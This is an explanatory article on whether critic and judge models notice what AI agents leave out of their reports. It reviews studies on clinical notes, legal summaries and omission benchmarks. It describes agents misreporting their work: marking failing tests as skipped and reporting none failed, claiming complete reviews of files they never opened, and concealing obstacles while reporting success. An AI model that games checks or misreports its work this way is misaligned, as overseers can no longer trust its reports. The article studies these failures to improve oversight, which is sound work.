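# Training AI overseers to notice what an agent left out

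## What counts as leaving something out, and do AI agents do it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It opens files, runs programs or searches the web, and at the end it writes a report on what it did and found. A long job can take hundreds of steps, and the person who assigned it rarely reads them all. They usually decide from the report whether to accept the work. The person or other model that makes this decision is the agent's overseer.

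Overseers often get help from other models. A critic is a model that identifies specific faults in another model's output, such as a function that crashes on empty input or a figure that does not match the log. A judge, which can be a person or a model, gives a verdict or score on an output or on a debate between two models.

Research on checking machine-written text has mostly concerned wrong statements, which the field calls hallucinations. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a February 2026 blog post, Reiter describes a quick search of the papers at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The search found 96 papers for "hallucination" and none for "omission". This is a crude test because people also study missing content under names like "coverage" and "completeness", but those other names are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

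### Defining an omission

A material fact is one that would change what a reasonable overseer decides. Let M be the set of material facts about a piece of work, A the set of facts available to the agent, and R the set of facts a reader can get from the agent's report. The omissions are then a set difference:

$$O = (M \cap A) \setminus R$$

Omissions are the material facts (M) that the agent had (A) but that did not reach the reader. Restricting the list to M matters because, as Reiter points out, most generated text summarises its input, and readers are better off without the unimportant parts. Restricting it to A means that nobody blames the agent for what it could not have known. A bug in a file the agent never opened is not an omission from its report, though the fact that it never opened the file may well be.

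Some omissions are much worse than others, so a plain count misleads. If each fact f has a weight w(f) for its importance, the weighted share of material facts missing from the report is

$$\frac{\sum_{f \in O} w(f)}{\sum_{f \in M \cap A} w(f)}$$

which runs from 0 for a complete report to 1 for a report with nothing material in it.

Both the weights and R are harder to determine than the notation suggests. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built a test set of clinical notes with known gaps and had models grade how much each detail mattered. Without a written standard, two models agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.662, but the graders and the details also differed between the two runs. Deleting a fact was also difficult, because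 32% of the 1,791 facts located in the complete notes appeared in more than one place, so a reader could often recover a fact after its main sentence was removed.

The opposite of an omission is a commission, a false, altered or invented statement in the report. A critic can point to a commission. Two faults related to omission are evasion, where a reply does not give the requested information, and thin argument, where a conclusion lacks the premises or evidence it needs.

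Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to fix how its software rounds refunds. After the agent's change, three of the software's 51 automatic tests fail, all on refunds in foreign currencies. The agent marks those three tests as "skipped", runs the tests again, and reports: "Refunds in pounds now round correctly. I ran the test suite after the change. 48 tests pass and none fail."

Every sentence in that report is true, because a skipped test neither passes nor fails. A typical fact-checker, which splits a text into separate claims and looks each one up, would approve it. The log contains 48 passes and no failures, and refunds in pounds do round correctly. The report contains no claim about the other three tests, so the fact-checker has nothing to look up about them. To find the gap, the overseer has to ask how many tests the suite contains and what happened to each one, even though nothing in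 the report prompts those questions.

Small changes to the story produce the other faults. If the agent had written that all 51 tests passed, that would be a commission. If the overseer asked whether the whole suite ran and the agent replied that the tests for pounds give no trouble, that would be an evasion. If the agent concluded that the software is ready for customers abroad and supported that only with the 48 passes, the argument would be thin. The agent could also emphasize the 48 passes by putting them in the first line and repeating them in the last. Emphasis is the prominence a claim gets from its position, length, repetition or wording. It is not a fault in itself, but it may draw an overseer's attention away from the gap.

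Not mentioning the three tests could also be harmless. If the shop sells only in pounds and is about to remove its foreign-currency code, knowing about the tests wouldn't change a sensible overseer's decision, and leaving them out is good editing. Where the fact does matter, the agent may have been careless. For example, it might have skipped the tests at step 40, and by step 300 the running notes it worked from no longer mentioned them. Or the agent may have left the tests out strategically, because mentioning them would put approval at risk.

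A careless agent and a strategic one can write identical reports, so a critic that sees only the report can't tell them apart. The difference may not matter to an overseer deciding on a single change, but it matters a lot to anyone training agents. Looking at many reports together can help reveal which kind of agent wrote them. A careless agent should leave out good news roughly as often as bad news, while an agent trying to get its work approved should leave out mostly bad news.

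### Scoring a critic

To measure whether a critic notices omissions, researchers need reports that they know are missing something. They usually start with a complete report and delete one fact. The complete version is the clean twin of the faulty one. In the refund example, the clean twin has one sentence that the faulty report lacks, about the three skipped tests.

The detection rate is the share of faulty reports that the critic flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound reports that it flags. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which a judge scores the faulty report below its sound counterpart. Ties count as half, so random guessing would get 0.5. The counts below are invented. They cover 100 pairs and three critics whose only score is whether they flag a report.

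| Critic | Faulty reports flagged | Clean twins flagged | Faulty report scored lower / tied / higher | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 20 / 65 / 15 | 0.525 |
| B | 25 | 3 | 24 / 74 / 2 | 0.61 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.50 |

A critic's detection rate is only useful alongside its false-alarm rate. Critic C flags every report, so it catches every faulty one but is worthless. Critic A catches more faulty reports than critic B, but B is much better. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 reports have a material gap. A raises 80 correct flags and 280 false ones, so only 22% of its flags are right, and an overseer would soon stop reading them. B raises 50 correct flags and 24 false ones, so 68% of its flags are right.

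When a judge can only flag a report or not, paired discrimination equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A judge that scores reports from 0 to 10 can do better, because it can score the faulty report slightly lower than the clean one without flagging either. Fox and colleagues treat paired discrimination as a ceiling partly for this reason, and partly because nobody has a clean version of the report to compare against in actual use. They call detection usable only if it beats the false-alarm rate by more than chance while false alarms stay at or below 10%. Most of the judges they tested performed close to chance on omissions.

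### How often agents leave things out

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents five reviewing jobs, including a security audit of a billing service, a go/no-go decision on a software release and the vetting of 240 mathematical proofs. Each job involved a collection of 100 to 519 files, small enough for the commercial models to take in at once. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their reviews and did not pressure them to hide anything. The researchers tested twelve models: eight commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, each in its maker's own command-line tool, and four with downloadable weights. Each model did every job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs.

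The researchers measured coverage from the transcript of each run, not from the agent's own account. A file counted as "touched" if a single line unique to it reached the agent's context, the text the model has in front of it. Even by this generous standard, the agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) then sorted those 774 incomplete runs by what the agent told the user. The agent admitted the gap in 19.6% of them, claimed a complete review in 52.8%, and did neither in 27.5%. The paper classes the last two groups as misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of incomplete runs.

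That headline figure therefore includes both false claims and silent omissions. In every misleading run, the reader fails to learn that files went unread, but in about two thirds of them the report makes a false claim that a critic with the transcript could catch. The mix differs a lot between models. In its 61 incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have read everything 36 times and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage only 8 times in 82 incomplete runs, and stayed silent 54 times. A fact-checker would look much more useful on Opus 5's reports than on Grok's.

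The silent reports closely resemble the refund example. In one release review, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" in a software team's backlog, but it had opened only 24 of 519 files. In contrast, an Opus 5 agent read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and told the user that the unread ones were "the main gap in what I'm telling you". The first two agents could have disclosed their gaps by adding one sentence.

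Agents that skipped files also missed more defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects they could have reported. Agents that skipped files without saying so missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most, 76.8%, but they had told their users the review was incomplete.

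A less prominent result fits the definition of omission even better. When all the evidence for a planted defect had entered the agent's context, the agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time, so it did not report about one in six. Whether these cases count as omissions depends on whether "available" means that the evidence was in the agent's context or that the agent recognised the defect. In the proof-review job, some agents restated a faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof, which suggests that they never noticed the fault. Researchers can check a transcript for what entered an agent's context but not for what the agent recognised, so it is more practical to count the defect as available and to remember that some of these cases are failures of understanding.

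The figures of 67.9% and 80.4% are not good estimates of the rates for agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered partly because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The judge's labels are consistent, though this doesn't show that they are correct. Across eight repeat judgements, the judge gave the same label every time for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. When its labels varied, the difference was mostly whether an agent had claimed full coverage or just not mentioned the gap.

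Requiring six of the paper's models to hand parts of the reading to helper agents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but raised the share of those reviews that were misleading from 80.7% to 93.8%. Overall, misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%, so an overseer who wants fewer of them should prefer the delegating agents.

The study deliberately leaves open whether the silent agents are careless or strategic, since its measure requires no inference about intent. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards appearing to finish the task, because a grader who sees only a convincing summary may rate it above a candid admission of partial work. They did not test whether this pressure causes the behaviour here, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. In other studies they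 cite, agents faced with broken tools and missing files concealed the obstacle and reported success, and some agents continue to conceal such problems when an overseer questions them.

The companies that build these models now measure related behaviour, and their results look better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is far less prone than its earlier models to leave flawed code unreported, which is one of the few direct measures of omission. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a web agency's commentary on the system card for those models (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing), reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 runs in the overclaiming study. Both figures may be right, because summarising some code is a small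 job, while reading hundreds of files is tedious and claiming to have finished is much easier than finishing. A low rate in a system card is therefore weak reassurance about long tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the models falsely claim to have finished tasks less often than previous models, but are less honest than recent Claude models when a system prompt pushes them to assert something false. Both findings concern false statements rather than omissions. OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra through more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks and counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for an earlier model, Sol. That total combines many kinds of misbehaviour, so we can't tell from it whether selective reporting rose or fell.

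### Evidence from clinical notes and legal summaries

Outside agent research, the longest record of people counting omissions by hand comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had people act out 11 scripts, adapted from real consultations, in front of two commercial scribes. Medical residents then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors (2.5 per note) and 54% of the other's (1.5 per note). Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, compared five scribes on 14 simulated visits and found that omissions made up 76.3% of errors on average. The oldest of the three studies found the highest share, 86.3%. In it, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create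 Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 transcripts of simulated visits with a one-line instruction to write a note.

The three audits are not fully independent, because Anderson and colleagues reused the 14 visits and the scoring lists from the ChatGPT-4 study, and the teams overlap. The scoring method also probably raises the share of errors that are omissions. A grader with a list of everything a note should contain records an omission for each missing item, including items a busy doctor might reasonably leave out, but has no such list of what a scribe might invent. Many of the omissions were still serious. Of the 13 errors that Anderson and colleagues rated as potentially causing severe harm or death, 9 involved omissions. In one case, two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

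Omissions are not always the most common error. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe with a camera took medication histories and made 46 errors in 2,160 data points: 36 commissions and 10 omissions. The camera presumably helped, and perhaps the task did too, since a blank is easy to notice in a record that needs a drug name, strength and dose for each medicine. People also leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the collection where they classified the discrepancies, 56% were missing facts.

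The findings of the scribe audits apply only partly to agents. They show that language models drop material facts when they condense a long record, even with no reason to deceive. But a scribe summarises other people's words, whereas an agent reports on its own work to someone who may reject it. An agent could therefore leave facts out by accident, as a scribe does, and also slant its report in its own favour.

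In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) tested whether taking a side changes which facts a model includes. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, summarise each of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions in different roles (judge, prosecutor or lawyer for one of the parties) and with no role. Other models then extracted the facts from each full decision, labelled each fact as favourable or unfavourable to one party, and checked whether it appeared in each summary.

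Summaries written as a party's lawyer included fewer of the facts than summaries for judges. The instructions might explain this, because the judge's prompt began by asking for a summary of the facts, while the lawyer's prompt asked for arguments supporting the client and the facts that backed them. A model that followed the lawyer's prompt exactly would leave out facts. Length does not explain the difference, since o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words and its summaries for judges 380.

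Slant here is the inclusion rate of favourable facts minus that of unfavourable ones, so 0.05 means that favourable facts were included five percentage points more often. In criminal cases, slant towards the defence was 0.012 or 0.041 in the defence summaries and 0.001 or 0.019 in the prosecutors' summaries, depending on which model did the labelling. The difference is in the expected direction but tiny, and the summaries with no role scored higher than either, at 0.047 and 0.048. Cho and colleagues conclude that advocates' summaries favour facts helpful to their side, but their no-role baseline makes that hard to accept as a claim about which facts were included.

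Human readers nevertheless saw a strong slant. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases and judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. Ten cases is a small sample, and the annotators' agreement on favourability was only moderate in criminal cases and weaker in private ones. If the result holds, though, most of the slant they noticed must have come from the arguments the models built around the facts and from what the models stressed, because the choice of facts barely differed in slant.

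## Do current critics notice gaps as well as they notice errors?

Three research groups have planted both omissions and added or false content in the same kind of document and counted how many of each a model caught. All three found that models miss far more of the omissions. The difference varies a lot with the model, the document and how much the model reasons before answering. The best-known figures come from models that are now well out of date.

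### Finding deleted lines with the original alongside

In the easiest version of the task, a model sees both the complete text and a shortened copy and must say what is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) built 4,302 such problems for *AbsenceBench* from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). They deleted about 10% of the lines from each text and asked 14 models to list exactly those lines. A short program could do this by comparing the two versions line by line.

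They scored the lists with F1, which combines precision p, the share of listed lines that really were missing, with recall r, the share of missing lines that the model listed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

A model that listed every line of a poem would have perfect recall but an F1 of only about 18%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, averaged an F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on pull requests. No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests, which are the closest of the three to an agent's work.

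For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems and pull requests and asked three of the models to find them. The models scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests, but only between 29.0% and 73.5% on omissions in the same two kinds of text. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a line about Hogwarts stands out in a code change, while a text with a line deleted often still reads well. Inserting lines in the style of the original would have been a fairer test.

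Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Some of the drop may be arithmetic, since a few wrongly listed lines lower precision more when there are few right ones to find. The drop is still a bad sign for oversight, where a report may lack only one important fact.

AbsenceBench's own site, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists only the original 14 models, so there are no official scores for models from 2026. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, has one newer result, a May 2026 entry on its page *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*. In that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than most of the models Fu and colleagues tested, scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on number sequences and 44.7% on pull requests as part of a pipeline that outputs code. The entry gives little detail, but the scores are consistent with the guess that a model can nearly solve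 two of the three tasks by writing a program to compare the texts. Such a program wouldn't help much with an agent's report, because the report isn't a copy of the log with some lines removed.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine of the newest models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a related task using 452 images edited to remove an essential part of what they show. The models correctly answered that the part was not visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of the edited images, and they were right about 94.2% to 99.8% of the unedited ones. Three human annotators scored 97.6% and 100%, respectively. When the models were wrong about an edited image, all nine answered more often that the part was clearly visible than that it was hard to see. The test doesn't measure how well these models notice gaps in reports, but it shows that newer models still sometimes fail to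 notice when something is missing.

### Clinical notes with one planted fault

In the clinical study by Fox and colleagues, each judge read the transcript of a consultation and one note about it, without seeing a complete version of the note. An overseer might similarly read an agent's log and its report, so the study is a better guide to oversight than AbsenceBench.

To measure detection, the researchers had to know exactly what each note lacked. A model first listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list for items that were unsupported, trivial or drawn from somewhere other than the transcript. On consultations the researchers had written themselves, this procedure recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had recorded. The researchers then used the list to repair the clinician's note, which became the clean version. To make the faulty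 version, they deleted one fact, and a panel of models from different families checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 71 passed this check, and the researchers discarded the rest.

The finished set has 500 pairs, of which 298 have a deletion and 202 have an added or altered statement. The main analysis used 495 of them. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model, which answered without reasoning first.

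| Judge checks for | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
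| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The judges that checked only for support were not told to look for gaps, and unsurprisingly found few. The four judges that also checked for completeness are a fairer test, but they did only slightly better on omissions. None of the eight judges was usable on single notes. The best scoring judge flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones. The yes/no judges that checked for completeness flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also about a third of clean ones.

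The judges mostly failed to tell the two notes apart. When the judge that scored both support and completeness read each note once, it gave the faulty note a lower score than the other note in 27% of the omission pairs, the same score in 63%, and a higher score in about 10%.

In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, another part of the note still states the deleted fact, so these arguably aren't omissions. The best judge scored 0.526 on these pairs, close to chance, and 0.690 on the 150 pairs where the fact was completely gone. Its overall omission score of 0.634 therefore somewhat understates how well it notices true gaps, but even 0.690 is far below its 0.939 on commissions. It did better when the deleted fact was critical (0.683) than when it was peripheral (0.568).

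Fox and colleagues built all the commission pairs earlier than most of the omission pairs, so a difference in construction could have created some of the gap. When they used only the uniformly built omission pairs, the best judge's gap grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329. That judge also scored 0.827 on clinical texts in which physicians unconnected with the study had labelled the errors, which supports the commission result. The omission result has no such outside check, because the only other physician-labelled benchmark for the same task comes entirely from a collection of consultations that Fox and colleagues had used to build their own benchmark.

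The result doesn't depend on these eight simple prompts. G-Eval, a widely used method in which a model scores a text on several named qualities, scored 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on commissions. The researchers also wrote the strongest single prompt they could, with eight worked examples about omissions. It scored 0.639 on omissions and 0.754 on commissions. The gap was narrower, but much of the narrowing came from doing worse on commissions.

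A Gemini model did better when Fox and colleagues reran two of the designs on it with identical prompts. It scored 0.951 and 0.961 on errors of commission but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so the asymmetry remained. However, the judge that scored completeness now flagged 19.1% to 20.5% of the notes with an omission and only 0.9% to 3.6% of the clean ones. That makes it usable by the researchers' standard, although it still misses about four out of five notes with omissions.

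Reasoning may explain much of the improvement, because users cannot turn it off in the Gemini model. Giving the original GPT judge a large reasoning budget raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on a held-out part of the benchmark, close to Gemini's 0.683. Its score on commissions also rose, and the gap between commissions and omissions widened. That comparison uses only 20 commission pairs, so it indicates the direction of the change but little about its size. The near-chance results come from one model family answering without reasoning, so they may not hold for LLM judges in general.

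Planted faults also differ from real ones. The researchers ran their best simple judge on 261 notes that commercial scribes had written, and it flagged 29.9% of those with a verified omission and 9.8% of those with no verified fault. It separated the two groups much better than it had with planted faults, where the figures were 8.3% and 6.5%. Real notes tend to lack more than one fact, which gives a judge more chances to notice something. A strict panel had also verified the omissions in this set, so they may be unusually clear. Agents' reports could also lack several facts, which would help a judge, but the log behind a report can be far longer than a medical consultation, which would probably make omissions harder to notice.

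Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output and so has an interest in showing that ordinary judges are inadequate. The team has released the benchmark, prompts and judgements, so other people can check the asymmetry.

### Answer keys and fact-checking scores

A critic often has no source document to compare a text with. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested this case with answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question. Each of their 240 keys listed English words with a particular meaning, taken from the lexical database WordNet. They made one version of each key with two wrong words added and another with two right words deleted. A model then reviewed the key and named words to remove and words to add.

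The reviewers were open-weight Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions caught 71% and 86% of the planted extras, but only 10% and 15% of the planted omissions. The 72-billion-parameter version caught 86% of the extras and 38% of the omissions. It caught more omissions partly by guessing, since it proposed an average of 5.5 unsupported additions to each key that was already correct, while the smaller models proposed a little over one. WordNet lacks some real synonyms, so a few of those additions may have been right.

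The difference is smaller with a stronger reviewer and an easier task. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 a list of 15 words, a mechanical rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to contain every word fitting the rule. To find an omission, the reviewer only had to check each word on the list. It caught 94% of the wrong words planted in the key and 64% of the planted omissions.

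However, GPT-5.1 also proposed edits to many correct keys, removing words from 64% of them and adding words to 54%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates from its detection rates leaves 0.30 for extras (95% interval 0.22 to 0.40) and 0.09 for omissions (−0.01 to 0.20), so the researchers could not distinguish its detection of omissions from a general habit of adding words. On the WordNet keys, the figures were 0.20 for extras and −0.27 for omissions.

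This correction is harsh because a false alarm counts whichever word the reviewer names, but a catch counts only if the reviewer names a planted word. The omission figure can therefore fall below zero even when the reviewer did no worse than random guessing. But the correction treats extras and omissions alike, so the comparison between them is still informative.

Reviewing a text in this way can make it more accurate without making it more complete. Suppose an answer key has eight right words and two wrong ones, and lacks four others. Removing the two wrong words raises the key's precision from 80% to 100%, but its recall stays at eight out of twelve, however many times the review is repeated. Similarly, a critic that only challenges false statements can make every sentence in an agent's report true, but the report will still omit the three skipped refund tests.

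Many automatic fact-checking scores ignore gaps by design. FActScore, a common one, is the share of a response's claims that a trusted source supports. If a response with 20 supported claims loses one, its score stays at 100%. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 6,733 questions. GPT-4o answered each question and then produced two altered answers, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, one altered answer dropped the sentence that named the Apache, and the other named the Sioux.

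For questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for normal answers, 82.8% for answers with the key fact removed and 76.6% for answers with it falsified. So answers that no longer answered the question scored very slightly higher on average than the originals.

Recall-based scores instead start from a list of facts that a good answer should contain and count how many are there. One such score fell from 27.7% to 19.1% when the key fact was missing, and a version limited to vital facts fell from 52.4% to 27.5%. These drops probably overstate the effect of losing one fact, because GPT-4o removed about a quarter of the content, reducing the average number of claims per answer from 22.4 to 16.9.

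The vital-facts score was also a poor way to detect omissions. When Wanner and colleagues used it to flag any answer that lacked a vital fact, it flagged 68% of the answers without the key fact and 54% of the normal ones. For open-ended questions, such as a request for someone's biography, the figures were 91% and 87%. A biography can leave out many facts that somebody might call vital, and so can a report on several hundred steps of work.

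### Why gaps are harder to find

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in how language models read. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, a transformer computes a query q, compares it with a key k_i for each token i that it can see, and takes in information from those tokens with weights

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

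where d is the length of the key. This operation is called attention. The weights always add up to 1, so a query for a line that isn't in the text still spreads its weight over lines that are. A deleted line has no tokens and therefore no keys, and nothing marks the place where it used to be.

To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever they had deleted something. With the marker "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of underscores helped somewhat less. Across the three models and both markers, F1 rose by an average of about 16 percentage points, or 35.7% in relative terms.

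This shows that models do much better when the gaps are marked, but not that attention causes them to miss unmarked ones. A marker would help a human proofreader too, because they could check one known place instead of searching the whole text. Fu and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, and they did not examine a model's attention near a gap. Fox and colleagues adopt the same explanation for clinical notes without testing it there. They also point out that markers can't fix the problem, since anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omission.

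Chen and colleagues offer an argument that applies to any reviewer, human or machine, even one with a perfect oracle that can tell it whether any word it names belongs in the key. The reviewer can expose a wrong word with one question because the word is written in the key, which makes it what Chen and colleagues call a witness against the key. Missing words leave no such witness. Suppose two possible correct answers, S₁ and S₂, agree about every word in the key but differ about some words outside it. Unless the reviewer happens to name one of those words, the oracle's replies will be the same whichever answer is correct, so the reviewer can't certify that the key is complete.

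The argument is valid, but it assumes that the reviewer can't go through all the candidates and doesn't know how many right answers there are. An overseer with the agent's log can often check every candidate or find out how many right answers to expect. In the refund example, the log lists 51 tests in the suite and the report accounts for only 48, so anyone who thinks to check the total will find the gap. The argument explains why a critic that sees only the report can never be sure that nothing is missing, but not why Fox and colleagues' judges missed so much with the whole transcript in front of them, or why GPT-5.1 missed a third of the omissions when it could see all 15 words.

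Those failures fit better with another of Chen and colleagues' findings, that models are much better at judging one candidate than at listing all the right ones. They gave models 15 words and a rule, and asked them either to judge each word separately or to list all the words that fitted the rule. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. With lists of numbers and rules such as "is even", the models scored 0.94 to 1.00 when judging and 0.66 to 0.79 when listing. The models could see every number and nearly always judged each one correctly, but they still missed some when they had to list the whole set.

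The models could interpret the rules correctly. When Chen and colleagues asked three models to write the rule as a short Python function and ran the function on the word list, the models scored 0.999, 0.978 and 0.999. The prompt stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code. Even so, the 3-billion-parameter model that scored 0.26 when listing words could write a program that listed them almost perfectly.

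Part of the listing problem comes from having to copy words and decide when to stop. Of the words the smallest model listed, 42% were not in the list it had received. Models scored higher when they filled in a checkbox for every word, which removed both tasks, but they still scored 0.23 to 0.30 lower than when they judged words one at a time.

To notice an omission in a report, a critic has to think of what the report should contain, which is like listing, and then check whether each item is there, which is like judging. If models are weak mainly at listing, they should miss omissions but still catch most false statements, because those are already in the report for them to judge. Applying the word-list results to reports is an inference, but the clinical study provides some support for it, since the most successful remedies there have a model list the transcript's facts before checking the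 note.

Results on images complicate this account. In *MissingBench-Verified*, models often reported that an essential part of an object was visible after it had been removed. The answer choices concerned whether that part was visible, so the models didn't have to come up with the missing item themselves, but they still got about half of the edited images wrong on average. Perhaps they answered from what such objects normally look like. A text critic could make a similar mistake by assuming that a report on a test run covered all the tests because such reports usually do.

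Reasoning closes most of the gap between judging and listing when a clear rule decides what belongs. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for listing words with reasoning turned off and 0.98 with a small amount of reasoning, about the same as its score for judging. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.88 to 0.96. A model that can reason before it answers can make the list by judging the words one by one.

Reasoning helps less reliably without such a rule. Chen and colleagues also had models write tests for a program from a description of what it should do, and compared how well those tests and the models' own judgements separated correct programs from incorrect ones. The judgements did better by 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 without reasoning and by 0.10 with it. For GPT-5.1, reasoning brought no improvement. The models often invented requirements or miscalculated the expected results, so this failure differs somewhat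 from forgetting an item on a list. But deciding what an agent's report should contain is more like writing tests than like finding words with double letters, because no simple rule picks out the material facts in a log. A critic has to work out what the overseer would want to know.

### Do human reviewers also miss gaps more often?

These explanations predict different results for human reviewers. People should notice omissions about as easily as errors if the cause is the way transformers attend to text, but they should also find omissions harder to notice than errors if the cause is that a reviewer has to think of the missing item.

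Fox and colleagues cite one study that favours the first prediction. Joshua Biro and co-authors planted faults in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues cautiously conclude that the asymmetry appears to be specific to machine judges.

One study of a different task is weak evidence for that. The physicians reviewed messages rather than clinical notes, and they had no source document, while the machine judges had the full transcript. Nobody matched the planted errors and omissions for difficulty across the two studies, so the physicians may have had harder errors to find. Their scores were also low, and if they were skimming, they could have missed most faults of either kind. Their equal scores would then be little evidence of how well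 people find gaps when they look carefully. In the other human studies that Fox and colleagues collected, detection rates were as high as 92%, depending on the task and on whether the reader had the source.

The image results give a cleaner comparison because people and models answered questions about the same pictures, and the people noticed almost every missing part. But checking for a named part of an object is much easier than working out which fact is missing from a page of text. A fair test for reports would give people and models the same source documents and the same planted faults. Fox and colleagues did not run such a test on their clinical notes.

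## Are critics led by what the agent stresses?

The tests described so far show that critics miss gaps, but they don't show that an agent can hide a gap by stressing something else. When Fox and colleagues deleted a fact from a clinical note, they did not emphasize anything else in it, and the judges still missed most of the deletions. A critic that reads every sentence with equal care can miss the three skipped refund tests because no sentence mentions them.

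To show that emphasis steers critics, an experimenter has to keep the facts in a report the same, change how prominent they are, and find that critics examine different things. If emphasis does lead critics astray, it would help to have another model rewrite each report in neutral language before the critic reads it. The rewriting would not help if critics miss gaps whatever the report stresses.

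### False notes and incomplete records

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could gather their own evidence by running code, querying databases and opening the files an agent left behind. Four judges assessed the same runs with and without a one-sentence claim in their instructions that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached a confident verdict. The claimed verdict was always the opposite of the judge's own.

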